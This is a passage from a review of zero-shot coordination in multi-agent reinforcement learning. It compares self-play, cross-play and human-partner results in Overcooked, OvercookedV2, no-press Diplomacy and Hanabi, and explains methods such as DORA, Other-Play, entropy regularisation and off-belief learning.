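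The researchers then looked for the same effect in the original kitchens. They trained ten self-play agents per layout and measured their self-play and cross-play scores. For comparison, they trained ten more that sometimes started practice games from different positions. To collect these positions, they periodically had all ten play one another during training and saved every tenth position. Each agent then resumed playing with its own copy, starting from positions drawn at random from this collection. Different agents never trained together, and the total amount of practice was the same as for the first ten.

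| Layout | Standard: self-play | Standard: cross-play | Added positions: self-play | Added positions: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

With standard training, cross-play scores fell sharply in three layouts, and some pairs failed completely. Training from more varied starting positions doubled the cross-play score in Coordination Ring, more than doubled it in Counter Circuit, and removed nearly all of the drop in Forced Coordination, and no pair failed completely. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the failures came mostly from poor coverage of positions during training, so the original Overcooked is not a suitable test of zero-shot coordination.

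The figures support the first part of this conclusion better in some layouts than in others. The gap between self-play and cross-play shrank by 87% in Forced Coordination, 58% in Counter Circuit and 40% in Coordination Ring. These percentages may understate the method's benefit, since the added positions also raised self-play scores. In Coordination Ring, some agents discovered a faster way of working worth about 300 points, and they would score less with a slower partner. The cross-play score of 198 nearly matches the original self-play score of 214.

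On the other hand, the test may have been easier than one with unfamiliar partners. The extra positions came from games between the same ten agents that later met in the test, so the agents had practised in the kinds of situation their partners would create. Sharing one collection of positions may also have led them to similar habits.

Good cross-play scores also don't show that an agent will play well with people. In Cramped Room, Gessler and colleagues' self-play agents scored almost as well with partners from other training runs as with their own, yet in the user study people did better there with the human-aware agent than with the self-play one. The agents in the user study were trained by a different team, so the comparison is loose, but it matches the result from Hanabi, where a bot that played well with others trained the same way did badly with club members. Separately trained agents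 may all use the kitchen in a similar way, which differs from how people use it. Gessler and colleagues expect unfamiliar situations to be a bigger problem with partners whose skills and strategies vary more than those of agents trained by one method.

### Practising in many kitchens

Carroll and colleagues had suggested another way to settle the question, which was to train a single agent to work in any layout. The agent would face so many situations that narrow habits would fail, and it might then learn through self-play to work the way people do.

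Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained an agent by plain self-play across many kitchens. Their program could generate about 10¹⁷ different solvable kitchens by taking the walls of the five original layouts and moving or adding pots, onions, plates and serving counters. The agent worked better with people than did agents that had trained in one kitchen with a varied population of partners. Participants also rated it the best teammate of all the agents in the study.

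The same researchers made a simpler game to show why this might work. Two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and must go to different green squares, one above them and one below. Ordinary self-play agents settle on a rule such as "red goes up, blue goes down" and fail with a partner that learned the reverse. Agents that had practised with randomly placed squares and starting points, but never on the test grid, scored 0.931 with new partners, where perfect adaptation to the partner would score 0.955. Varied practice can therefore reduce failures that seem to come only from clashing conventions.

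Training by self-play across many generated kitchens does not get rid of conventions altogether. Zhang and colleagues found that agents that had each trained this way still disagreed about which way to go around Coordination Ring. When holding an onion in the bottom left corner, some preferred to go up and start a clockwise lap, while others preferred to go right and start an anticlockwise one. Carroll and colleagues had seen the same disagreement between agents and people. In a separate game where two agents must meet at the same goal, agents trained with goals in many places handled new goal positions well but lost points with new partners.

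Zhang and colleagues then trained an agent with such a group as its partners, again across many kitchens. In a study with 73 people, it scored higher in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit than an agent trained across many kitchens with only a copy of itself. Practice with several partners may explain the higher scores, but the new agent was also trained to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, so the study does not isolate the effect of the partners.

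Conventions and unfamiliar positions can also make each other worse. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) blame coordination failures mainly on conventions that differ between training runs. In one test, four agents start in the centre of a five-by-five grid and must reach four different goals. The agents can divide the goals in 24 ways, and self-play settles on one. Self-play agents scored 990 with their training partners and 77 with other partners.

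The agents could all see one another, so an agent that saw another heading for the same goal could have turned towards a free one if it had ever practised doing so. In a game that lasts many steps and hides nothing, a clash of conventions need only delay the players briefly, but it ruins the whole game when they don't know how to recover. This would explain why Gessler and colleagues' agents improved so much in Coordination Ring even though nothing in their training could have taught them which way round to go. Two agents may still meet head-on, but they would know how to recover.

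### Expecting too much of a partner

The remaining explanation is that self-play trains an agent for a partner who plays optimally. The best early evidence is the planner without a human model, which did badly with the proxy even though no position was unfamiliar to it. Carroll and colleagues noticed that much of the loss seemed to come from timing, because the planner planned for a partner who moved with perfect efficiency and the proxy was much slower.

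*Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn, 2024) introduces Albatross, an agent that estimates how well its partner plays. It describes the partner with a single number, τ, and assumes they choose an action a with probability proportional to exp(τu(a)), where u(a) is the action's expected payoff. At τ = 0, the partner acts at random. At τ = 2, an action worth one unit more than another is about seven times as likely, and at high values the partner almost always picks the best action. Albatross trains with simulated partners across the whole range and then, during a game, looks for the τ that best fits its partner's moves so far. In Overcooked, the estimate settles within about 20 to 30 steps.

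Albatross acts differently depending on its estimate of τ. In one position in Asymmetric Advantages, a soup is ready and the partner has the shorter route to a serving counter. If the estimate is high, Albatross leaves the soup to the partner and fetches an onion for the next one. If the estimate is low, Albatross fetches a dish and delivers the soup itself.

With a partner cloned from human games, Albatross scored 37.6% more on average than the best earlier method in the comparison, and it led in every layout except Forced Coordination. The gain could have come from judging the partner's skill, or from training with partners of every skill level, which also takes an agent into a wider range of positions. In a second test, in Counter Circuit, Mahlau and colleagues set τ, the agent's estimate of its partner's skill, by hand and changed nothing else about the agent. Small errors made little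 difference, but the score dropped considerably when τ greatly overstated the partner's skill. The agent had the same training in each case, so the loss came from expecting too much of the partner. The partner was again a clone, and a person might have adapted and made up for some of the error.

In the original kitchens, the strongest evidence is that separately trained agents fail together mainly because they end up in unfamiliar positions. The evidence also suggests that conventions play a smaller role, most clearly over the direction of travel in Coordination Ring, and that agents separately lose points by overrating their partners. Nobody has done a similar breakdown of the points that self-play agents lose with people.

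### A kitchen with secrets

Gessler and colleagues redesigned the game as OvercookedV2 so that covering many positions in training would no longer be enough. Soups have different recipes, and a sign shows which one to cook. In their tests, each agent sees only the area within two cells of itself, and in most of the new layouts only one agent can see the sign. Serving the right soup earns 20 points and serving the wrong one loses 20, so with two possible recipes, an agent that guesses averages zero points.

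The new layouts differ in how the agents can share what they know. In one type, the agent that sees the sign can press a button that shows its partner the recipe, for a small points penalty. Another type has no button, but both agents learn whether each delivery was correct, so they could work out a code as they go. A third type has neither the button nor this feedback, so an agent has to infer the recipe from the ingredients its partner puts in the pot.

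Self-play agents avoided the penalty for pressing the button by inventing signals, such as leaving a particular ingredient on the middle counter. In the simpler of the two button layouts, they averaged 154 points with their own partners and −55 with agents from other runs, which is worse than guessing. A partner that reads the signal backwards will cook the wrong soup every time, just as the listeners in Tiny Hanabi were wrong on every deal. Varying the starting positions, which had worked well in the old kitchens, raised the cross-play score only from −55 to −17. In the simpler of the layouts where agents had to form a code during the game, it raised the score from −81 to −55.

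Coverage still mattered in layouts where an agent's ordinary work revealed the recipe. In the simpler of these layouts, added positions raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112, compared with a self-play score of about 170. An attentive partner can learn something about the recipe by seeing an onion go into the pot, so the agents had less need of a private code. Gessler and colleagues also tried Other-Play and Fictitious Co-Play, a method that trains an agent with a range of partners. No method scored as high with new partners in any of the new layouts as ordinary self-play agents scored with their own.

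## What happens when a self-play agent joins human players in Diplomacy?

Hanabi and Overcooked give all players the same score. In the board game Diplomacy, only one player can win, but players usually need help from their rivals to do so. A popular two-player version uses the same map and orders. Researchers have trained self-play agents on both versions, and comparing the results can show what changes when rivals also have to cooperate.

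### Orders, supports and signals

Diplomacy, first sold in 1959, is set in Europe before the First World War. Seven players each control one power: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. Each power starts with three or four centres and the same number of units (armies and fleets), and it gains or loses units as its number of centres changes. A player who controls 18 centres wins outright. The game uses no dice. In the standard game, players negotiate in private between turns, but in the "no-press" version they cannot send messages.

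On each turn, every player secretly writes an order for each of their units, and all the orders take effect at once. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit, and fleets can carry armies across water. All units are equally strong, so a unit needs support from another to drive out one that is holding its position.

A support order has to match the move it supports exactly. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an army in Marseille that supports another army's move from Paris to Burgundy. If the second army moves elsewhere or stays in Paris, the support has no effect. The support also fails if an enemy attacks Marseille.

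Players can support each other's units as well as their own. Suppose two neighbours each have a unit next to the same enemy province. If one attacks and the other supports, they take it. If both attack, they block each other, and if both support, neither unit moves. The plan would work whichever player attacked, but they cannot discuss who should.

When players cannot talk, they can signal only through their orders. Paquette and colleagues explain that a player may propose an alliance by supporting a neighbour, or a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland. Some versions of the game accept impossible orders, which lets players send more signals. For example, Russia can suggest that France attack England by ordering its army in St Petersburg to support a move from Paris to London, although St Petersburg is too far away to help. Such a signal works only if the other player knows the custom.

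### Why a game with one winner requires cooperation

To win, a power that begins with three or four units has to reach 18 centres against six others. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, describe cooperation as "almost essential" to winning. The other players also often cooperate to hold a leader below 18 centres and force a draw. About 60% of the more than 150,000 human games that Paquette and colleagues collected ended in a draw.

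Researchers usually score a draw by squaring each player's number of centres and dividing by the sum of all the squares. If three survivors hold 16, 12 and 6 centres, they score 59%, 33% and 8%. An outright winner scores 100%. The seven scores always add up to 100%, so equally good players would average 14.3% each. The fixed total makes the game zero-sum, but, as in the three-player voting game, an equilibrium policy does not guarantee an even share.

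People find it hard to cooperate without talking. In the no-press games Paquette and colleagues examined, 14.7% of support orders went to another power's unit. Only 7.7% of those orders were effective, meaning the attack or defence would have failed without them. In games with private messages, players supported each other about as often, but 23.6% of those orders were effective.

### How DORA learns from scratch

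Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained DORA (Double Oracle Reinforcement learning for Action exploration), the first agent to learn seven-player Diplomacy without human data. The game's main difficulty is the number of possible actions. An action is a complete set of orders, one for each unit. A player may control up to 17 units, each with 26 valid orders on average, so there are often more than 10²⁰ possible actions on a single turn.

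DORA uses two neural networks to reduce the search. A value network estimates each player's final score from a given position. A proposal network generates candidate actions, and DORA keeps up to 50 for each player. It then treats the turn as a small game in which every player picks one action from their list and the value network scores the resulting position.

To find an equilibrium of this small game, DORA uses a method called regret matching. It plays the small game 256 times in simulation and keeps a running total R(a) for each of a player's actions, called its regret. If the other players choose the actions b in one round, the update is

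R(a) ← R(a) + u(a, b) − Σ π(a′) u(a′, b),

where u is the player's estimated score, π is the player's current policy, and the sum runs over all the actions on the player's list. The regret of an action grows when it would have done better than the current policy. In the next round, the player chooses among the actions with positive regret, in proportion to its size. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average policy over many rounds approaches an equilibrium. With seven players there is no such guarantee, although the method has worked well in practice.

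In training, DORA plays all the powers and usually draws each one's orders from the equilibrium it has just calculated. It then trains the value network to predict the scores in that equilibrium, and the proposal network to propose the actions that the equilibrium favours. The two networks improve together over many games.

In this loop, DORA can't learn an action that the proposal network never suggests. Bakhtin and colleagues show a position in which a French army threatens Austria's centres. Only two of Austria's more than four million possible actions drive the army out and leave it no good retreat. Human opponents quickly found these actions, but an early version of the agent did not consider them.

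DORA therefore searches for new actions as it trains. It takes an action that already looks good, picks a place on the map and randomly changes the orders of the player's units around it. It tries up to 1,000 variations, and if the best one clearly improves on the current equilibrium, DORA adds it to the list and recalculates the equilibrium. In the two-player game, this search raised the agent's rating by about 96 Elo points, enough to win roughly 63% of games against the version without it.

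Each calculation produces a policy for every player in the game. DORA chooses its orders in response to what copies of itself would do in the same position, and its training never tests whether other players would do the same.

### Two players

In the two-player version, France plays Austria. Five leading players of this version, including the top-ranked player on the website webDiplomacy, played 26 games against DORA. They could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% as France, the harder side, for an average of 87%.

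Some of this was luck, because DORA picks its orders partly at random. Bakhtin and colleagues corrected for it by taking the opponent's orders on each turn as given and comparing the orders DORA drew with the average of all the orders it might have drawn. They subtracted the difference from the result, which lowered DORA's average result to 78%. None of the five players had a winning record against DORA.

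DORA was still far from a true equilibrium. Bakhtin and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it, and that program won 90.5% of its games. An exact equilibrium policy would have won at least half on average if the players alternated sides. DORA beat the best human players because it made fewer or smaller mistakes than they did, and playing in its own style did not hold it back.

### Seven players

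For the full game, Bakhtin and colleagues compared agents by placing one among six copies of another. The most important opponent was Gray and colleagues' SearchBot, which starts with a policy cloned from the games of above-average human players. On each turn, it calculates an equilibrium among the actions that the clone rates as most likely, assuming that everyone will play like the clone afterwards. In 116 anonymous games on webDiplomacy, it scored 26.6% and ranked among the top 2% of players. A weaker opponent was DipNet, an earlier clone by Paquette and colleagues that does not look ahead.

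| One agent | Six opponents | Score of the one agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DipNet | DORA | 0.0% |
| DORA, one run | DORA, another run | 7.5% |
| DORA, another run | DORA, one run | 3.2% |

SearchBot scored almost nothing in a game with six copies of DORA, so DORA is not simply a weak player. Nor is it simply the stronger player, since it scored somewhat less than an equal share of 14.3% among six SearchBots. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that DORA learned to play well within an equilibrium very different from the one people play.

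A low score for a single outsider doesn't prove this, however. Gray and colleagues had earlier invited the top two finishers at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to play against six copies of SearchBot. They averaged 5.7% over 35 games, although they scored 39.1% against six copies of DipNet. These experts had plenty of experience with human conventions, but six copies of a strong agent are hard for anyone to beat. DORA's 11.0% was higher than the experts' score against SearchBot, though the tests were separate and the experts' sample was small.

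The two DORA runs are better evidence because they used the same method with different random seeds, so they were probably about equally skilled. If they had also been compatible, each would have scored about 14.3% among copies of the other. Instead, both did badly, as separately trained agents had done in Hanabi.

The clash probably comes from training rather than from the calculation on each turn. To check this for SearchBot, Gray and colleagues calculated equilibria independently for the same positions and found that a mixture of them was still close to an equilibrium. So separate calculations can be compatible if they start from the same human policy. Two DORA runs have no such shared starting point because they begin from different random networks. As in Overcooked, unfamiliar positions may also have lowered the scores, and the test does not separate this effect from the clash.

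DORA's score of 22.8% against six DipNets complicates this account. DipNet was trained only on human games, so an agent that could not cope with human conventions at all should have done badly there too. It seems that an agent can score above average among human-like players through tactical skill alone if those players are weak enough. But 22.8% was unimpressive for a strong agent. SearchBot scored 49.4% against the same opponents, and even a newer network that only imitated people, with no search, scored 23.4%. Against six SearchBots, however, the imitator scored only 2.1%, so DORA was clearly the better player against strong opposition.

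The comparison between the two versions of the game is also imperfect. The seven-player games lasted four to five times as long and each turn took far more computing, so Bakhtin and colleagues used smaller networks and more approximations. DORA may therefore have been a weaker player in the full game for reasons unrelated to conventions. It also faced people in the two-player game but other programs in the seven-player one.

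### Two hundred games with people

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, retrained DORA and tested it with human players in the full game. They entered it in a 200-game tournament alongside three agents that had learned from human games. Each game had one agent and six people, and each agent played 50 games. The 62 participants ranged from beginners to experts and came from webDiplomacy and Diplomacy mailing lists.

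All players were anonymous. People knew that one opponent was a program, but not which one, so they couldn't gang up on it or learn its habits from one game to the next. The organisers paid the human players by the hour instead of by results to discourage cheating. Players had five minutes per turn, and from the game year 1909 each game had a set chance of ending at the start of every year. The contractor running the tournament mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so games earlier than planned.

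DORA's average score was 13%, with a standard error of 3 points. The other three agents, which had used human data, averaged between 23% and 27%. 39 people and all four agents played at least five games, and these 43 players were ranked by an Elo rating that adjusted for the strength of their opponents and the powers they were given. DORA ranked 32nd, below 28 people and above 11, while the other agents placed first, third and sixth.

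DORA played at an average level in these games. Its score of 13% is statistically indistinguishable from the 14.3% that each of seven players would get from an even split, and the six people in its games must have averaged about 14.5% each. The self-play bot in Hanabi did much worse with people, as club members scored less than half as much with it as it scored with its own copy. DORA's result is still disappointing because the same method beat the best human players when there were only two players.

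The failure is probably milder partly because Diplomacy players have separate scores. A misunderstood hint in Hanabi hurts the whole team, but a Diplomacy player whose alliances fail can still defend itself and benefit from other players' mistakes. DORA's human opponents could not talk to each other either, and the figures on support orders suggest that most attempts at cooperation in no-press games achieve little, even between people.

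Three expert players also reviewed seven games by each agent without knowing which agent was which. They agreed that DORA cooperated poorly. One thought its supporting moves were often reasonable but it misjudged what people would do. In a game as Turkey, it repeatedly left itself open to Russia, as though Russia would not attack, and it didn't allow for players who wanted revenge. Another saw it start fights without securing the support it needed to win them. The third found that it turned all its neighbours against it by attacking too many at once.

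These mistakes are what one would expect from an agent that assumes every other player is a copy of itself. But the experts also criticised its tactics, including poor openings, weak defence and blunders that had nothing to do with other players, so conventions were probably not its only problem. It is impossible to tell from the tournament how many points it lost for each reason, because nobody tested a version with the same tactical skill and a better knowledge of people.

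### Why a human start is not enough

One possible remedy is to train an agent on human games before self-play, so that it might keep human conventions while losing human mistakes. Paquette and colleagues tried this with DipNet in 2019, and self-play made the agent somewhat stronger but less cooperative. One self-play agent won 14.0% of its games against six copies of the agent trained only on human games, while one of those earlier agents won only 6.2% against six self-play agents. When each agent played with its own copies, 10.2% of the earlier agent's supports for other powers were effective, compared with 5.3% after self-play. Self-play had therefore not simply replaced human conventions with equally effective ones.

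In 2021, Bakhtin and colleagues tried the same idea with a training loop much like DORA's, starting from networks trained on human games. In one version, which they called HumanDNVI, self-play updated both networks. In another, HumanDNVI-NPU, a frozen network trained on human games proposed all the actions during training. (NPU stands for "no proposal update".) They tested both at several points in training:

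| Agent | Training updates | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanDNVI | 100,000 | 30.6% | 20.5% |
| HumanDNVI | 300,000 | 25.3% | 18.6% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | 50,000 | 45.6% | 36.3% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | 100,000 | 41.4% | 34.3% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | 300,000 | 35.9% | 28.4% |

All of these scores are well above 14.3%, and most are far above DORA's. But they fall as training continues, and the agent with the least training scored highest. The standard errors are around two points, so the smaller drops could be chance, though HumanDNVI-NPU's fall of 8 to 10 points probably is not.

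An agent that starts out playing like people drifts away from human play during self-play because its partners are copies that change along with it. At first the copies all play like people, so a change that works with them should also work with people. Then every copy adopts the change, and the agent next learns to play with these altered copies. The reward depends only on how the copies do together, so it does not penalise a move merely because no person would expect it.

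An invented example shows how an agent can improve at first and then get worse. Two neighbours can cooperate in three ways, A, B or C, and both receive the same payoff:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2.2 |
| C | −1 | 2.2 | 3 |

Suppose people choose A 60% of the time and B 40%, and never choose C. With a human partner, A scores 0.6 on average, B scores 0.8 and C scores 0.28. An agent cloned from people therefore averages 0.68 with them. Self-play first moves the agent towards B, which also raises its average score with people. But once copies of the agent choose B more than five times in six, C becomes the better reply, and they all switch to C. They now score 3 with each other and 0.28 with people, less than the clone's 0.68.

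Stopping training early would have kept the agent at B. Freezing the proposal network, as in HumanDNVI-NPU, also gives partial protection, because the agent then practises only with actions that people might plausibly choose. It can still come to prefer the less common ones. Its value network also learns from self-play, where the other players are copies of the agent. If the copies don't attack each other, the network will rate a position highly even when it is safe only if a neighbour doesn't attack.

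An agent's starting point still affects how it learns to play. One HumanDNVI-NPU scored 3.2% among six DORAs, and one DORA scored 2.2% among six copies of HumanDNVI-NPU, so the two had ended up with incompatible ways of playing. HumanDNVI-NPU played much more like humans than DORA did.

When Bakhtin and colleagues retrained these agents in 2022, they measured the drift by checking how often each agent's preferred order matched the human player's in about 630 games it had not trained on. The version with a human start and unrestricted self-play, now called DNVI, predicted human orders less accurately as training went on. The researchers also played each agent in a mixed group of programs built largely on human data. The version with the frozen proposal network scored 20%, DNVI 15% and DORA 13%, each with a standard error of about one point. By the end of training, DNVI's human start gave it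 little advantage over DORA, which had started from nothing. The agents that won the tournament avoided this through human regularisation, which penalised departures from human play throughout training.

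## Can training rule out arbitrary conventions without human data?

Human regularisation kept the best Diplomacy agents close to human play, but it needs a large collection of human games. Other researchers train without human data and change the training objective so that separate runs don't learn incompatible conventions. Most of this work uses Hanabi, where self-play reliably produces incompatible conventions and researchers can detect them from cross-play scores.

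### Other-Play

Ordinary self-play searches for the joint policy π with the highest average score J(π¹, π²), where π¹ and π² are the two players' parts of it. Other-Play searches instead for

max over π of E_φ J(π¹, φ(π²)).

Here φ is one of the game's symmetries, or relabellings that leave the game unchanged, and E_φ is the average over all of them. For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues used the 120 ways of shuffling the five colours. The policy φ(π²) is what the partner would have learned if the colours had different names. If π² plays its second card after a red hint, and φ swaps red and blue, φ(π²) plays its second card after a blue hint.

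Before every practice game, the training program shuffles the colours separately for each player. Suppose player 1 sees the true colours and player 2 sees red and blue swapped. When player 1 points out a red card in player 2's hand, player 2 is told that the card is blue. Player 2 also sees the red stack as blue, so it can still work out whether the card fits. If the card fits and player 2 plays it, the program adds it to the red stack and both players receive the point.

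Suppose the agent has started to use "red" as a code for "discard your first card". Its partner sees the hint under a random colour, so the message gets through only one time in five. The code is no longer worth using, but hints that work under any set of colour names are still useful.

Hu and colleagues prove that a policy's Other-Play score equals the average score of two players who each follow a separately shuffled version of it. Training therefore aims for a high score with a partner who learned the same policy but broke the symmetries differently. In the lever game, the odd lever scores highest on this measure, so Other-Play agents choose it and make the same choice as partners from other training runs.

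In Hanabi, the researchers added Other-Play to the self-play method SAD. They also tried an auxiliary task, in which the agent learns to predict whether a card is playable, safe to discard or unknown. For each combination they trained 12 models and paired them with one another:

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
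| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The auxiliary task helped slightly more than Other-Play did, although it has nothing to do with symmetries. Hu and colleagues think it encourages agents to act on literal information and confident predictions. Self-play scores hardly changed, so conventions that treat all colours alike worked about as well for the agents as the colour codes had. The Other-Play bot that did better with the board-game club came from the last group.

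### What colour shuffling leaves in place

Other-Play worked best with the simplest networks. With larger ones, agents found conventions that still worked when the colours were shuffled. One agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Because all five colours mean the same thing, shuffling them does not change the message. An agent from another run has no reason to read a colour hint that way, and the agent that used this convention was the worst partner for the best agent trained with SAD and Other-Play.

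Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) found in *Off-Belief Learning* that agents trained with Other-Play in Hanabi consistently use rank hints to tell a partner to play a card. These agents averaged 21.77 points with one another, but only 4.05 with an agent steered towards colour hints and 8.55 with an agent trained to imitate human players. Other-Play had made separate training runs agree on a convention, but a partner who preferred colour hints still could not follow it.

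Someone also has to list the game's symmetries before training starts. This is easy for Hanabi's colours but may be hard in other games. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) notes that an existing method for learning symmetries finds only approximate ones and may miss some. (A Dec-POMDP is the standard mathematical description of a cooperative game with hidden information.) The paper adds that even with a complete list, several incompatible policies can tie for the best Other-Play score.

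The usual way of testing the method is also open to doubt. Zero-shot coordination is meant to work between agents programmed by different people, but the usual test runs one program with several random seeds. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, wrote 22 versions of Other-Play for Yokai, a newer cooperative game proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. The versions differed in details such as network type and learning-rate schedule, and each produced eight agents.

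Wolski and colleagues dropped 11 versions whose agents scored below 5 with their own partners. Agents from the other 11 averaged 4.85 points with partners from a different version and 4.89 with partners from the same one, so the usual test of pairing agents from the same version had not overstated the method's performance. But one team wrote all the versions for a single game, and versions written by independent programmers might differ more.

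### More randomness in training

Forkel and colleagues found a way to avoid symmetry breaking without a list of symmetries. They illustrate the problem with a game in which two players each choose an action at the same time and both receive the payoff shown:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| B | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In self-play, agents settle on either A or B and score 2. Agents that settled on different options score −2 when paired, so pairs drawn from a large population average about 0. Strangers who cannot tell A from B do best by choosing C, which always gives 1.

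Reinforcement learning often includes an entropy bonus, a small reward for spreading probability over several actions. A large enough bonus keeps the agent from settling on A or B. While a partner chooses A and B equally often, the 2 and the −2 cancel and A and B each earn less than 1 on average, so C becomes the most likely choice. After training, the agent always takes its most likely action, C, which earns 1 with any partner trained the same way.

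Forkel and colleagues prove that in every cooperative game, if the bonus is above some threshold, an idealised version of training reaches the same policy from any starting point, and that this policy respects every symmetry of the game. In Hanabi, agents trained by plain self-play with a high bonus scored nearly the same in cross-play as in self-play, and Forkel and colleagues claim the best cross-play between seeds to date. In Overcooked, cross-play kept improving as the bonus rose to five times the largest they had seen in earlier work.

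The result also means that some of the very low cross-play scores in the literature may be partly due to a training setting that researchers had not explored, rather than to self-play alone. But in Yokai and in a small game built for the purpose, a bonus large enough to make all runs agree left the agents with an extremely poor policy, even after they dropped the randomness.

### Off-belief learning

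Other-Play and the entropy bonus act on symmetries, but the "fifth card" convention shows that a convention can be consistent with every symmetry and still be arbitrary. Off-belief learning instead controls how agents interpret one another's moves. The chance that Ben could play his red card was 30% or 100%, depending on the policy Ann used to choose her hint. In self-play, the way agents give hints and the way they interpret them change together and can settle on any pairing that works.

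Off-belief learning takes a fixed base policy π₀ and trains a new policy π₁ as if π₀ had made every past move and π₁ will make every future one. For a player who has seen the history τⁱ, the value of an action a is

Q(a | τⁱ) = Σ B₀(τ | τⁱ) [r(τ, a) + V₁(τ, a)].

The sum runs over every complete course of the game, τ, that fits what the player has seen. B₀(τ | τⁱ) is the probability of that course if everyone so far had followed π₀. The immediate reward is r, and V₁ is the average reward still to come if everyone follows π₁ from then on. The new policy favours actions with higher values:

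π₁(a | τⁱ) = exp(Q(a | τⁱ)/T) / Σ exp(Q(a′ | τⁱ)/T).

At a low temperature T, the agent almost always takes the best action. Hu and colleagues prove that, for a given π₀ and T, there is only one such π₁. Working backwards from the end of the game shows why. No moves follow the last one, so its values depend only on the rules and π₀, and they determine the policy for that move. That policy then determines the values one move earlier, and so on back to the start. The random starting network therefore does not affect π₁.

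At level 1, π₀ chooses moves at random. A random player is as likely to point out a useless card as a playable one, so the hint tells Ben only that the card is red, and his estimate stays at 30%. (The rules forbid hints that match no card, so a random legal hint reveals very slightly more than this.) Level 1 still learns to give useful hints because its future partner also plays π₁ and will make good use of facts. Ann can tell Ben the card's colour and then its rank, and he will play it.

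A small game shows the difference between the two assumptions. Alice sees a cat or a dog. She can signal to Bob with a light bulb, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that he sees the pet too, or end the game and gain 1 point. Bob can guess the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or end the game and gain 0.5 points.

Self-play agents used the light as a code for the pet and earned 10 points. When Hu and colleagues paired agents from ten separate runs, about half the pairs earned 10 and the rest lost 10. Under off-belief learning, Bob treats the light as a random event, so guessing would earn 0 on average and he would stop for 0.5 instead. Alice can end the game for 1 point, or remove the barrier so that Bob can see the pet, which earns 10 − 5 = 5. She removes the barrier in every run. If she instead expected Bob's future moves to be random, she would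 see no point in showing him the pet and would end the game for 1.

### Adding interpretation one level at a time

Exact calculation is infeasible in Hanabi, so Hu and colleagues first trained a network on games played by π₀ to predict a player's hand from what that player had seen. At each turn while training π₁, the program sampled a hand from the network's predictions and played the agent's chosen move in a simulated game where the agent held that hand. The partner replied in that game using the current π₁, and the program used the result to update the move's value.

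Repeating the procedure with level 1 as the base policy produces level 2. Level 1 tends to share facts that help its partner, so at level 2 a hint suggests that the hinted card is useful. If a partner passes up a move that looks good, this also suggests at level 2 that the partner can see a reason against it. Level 3 uses level 2 as its base policy, and so on.

Each row below averages five training runs. The clone comes from games that people played on an online board-game site.

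| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With human clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 shows how far a team can get almost without conventions. Its players knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards they played. For about 28%, they knew only the rank, and in the cases Hu and colleagues inspected, the card was safe to play whatever its colour. Three further levels of interpretation added only about three points in self-play and about as much with the clone, where most of the gain came at level 2.

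Even the level 4 agent scored seven points less with the clone than with other level 4 agents, though the clone's own mistakes account for part of this gap. Hu and colleagues report the clone's score with copies of itself for three-player games, where it scored 17.46. In those games, the best off-belief agent averaged 14.09 with the clone, and the Other-Play agent averaged 12.18.

The levels also move towards a particular convention, so a higher level can lower the score with an unfamiliar partner. Between levels 1 and 4, the score with the agent that favours colour hints rose from 13.21 to 21.78. With a partner that favours rank hints, it rose from 10.83 to 15.99 at level 2, then fell to 14.46.

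A unique policy can still be a poor one, and the proof of uniqueness covers only games in which players take turns. A game with simultaneous moves can be converted by putting the moves in order and hiding the first from the second player, but off-belief learning then does poorly on the lever game. The second player assumes that the first pulled a lever at random, so each full-value lever is worth 0.1 on average and the 0.9 lever is worth 0.09. At a low temperature, the second player picks one of the nine full-value levers at random. The first player then does best to pick one of the nine as well, and they match one time in nine. Other-Play finds the 0.9 lever because it takes the partner's symmetry breaking into account, while off-belief learning only prevents the players from agreeing on a code.

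In practice, higher levels in the cat-and-dog game also began to differ between runs because some positions came up too rarely for accurate learning. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Off-Team Learning* that the network that predicts hidden cards has to work in positions unlike those it trained on, and they propose two methods to deal with the mismatch. Hu and colleagues also note that people, unlike their agents, adapt to a partner and introduce conventions during a game.

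### K-level reasoning, before and after a change in training

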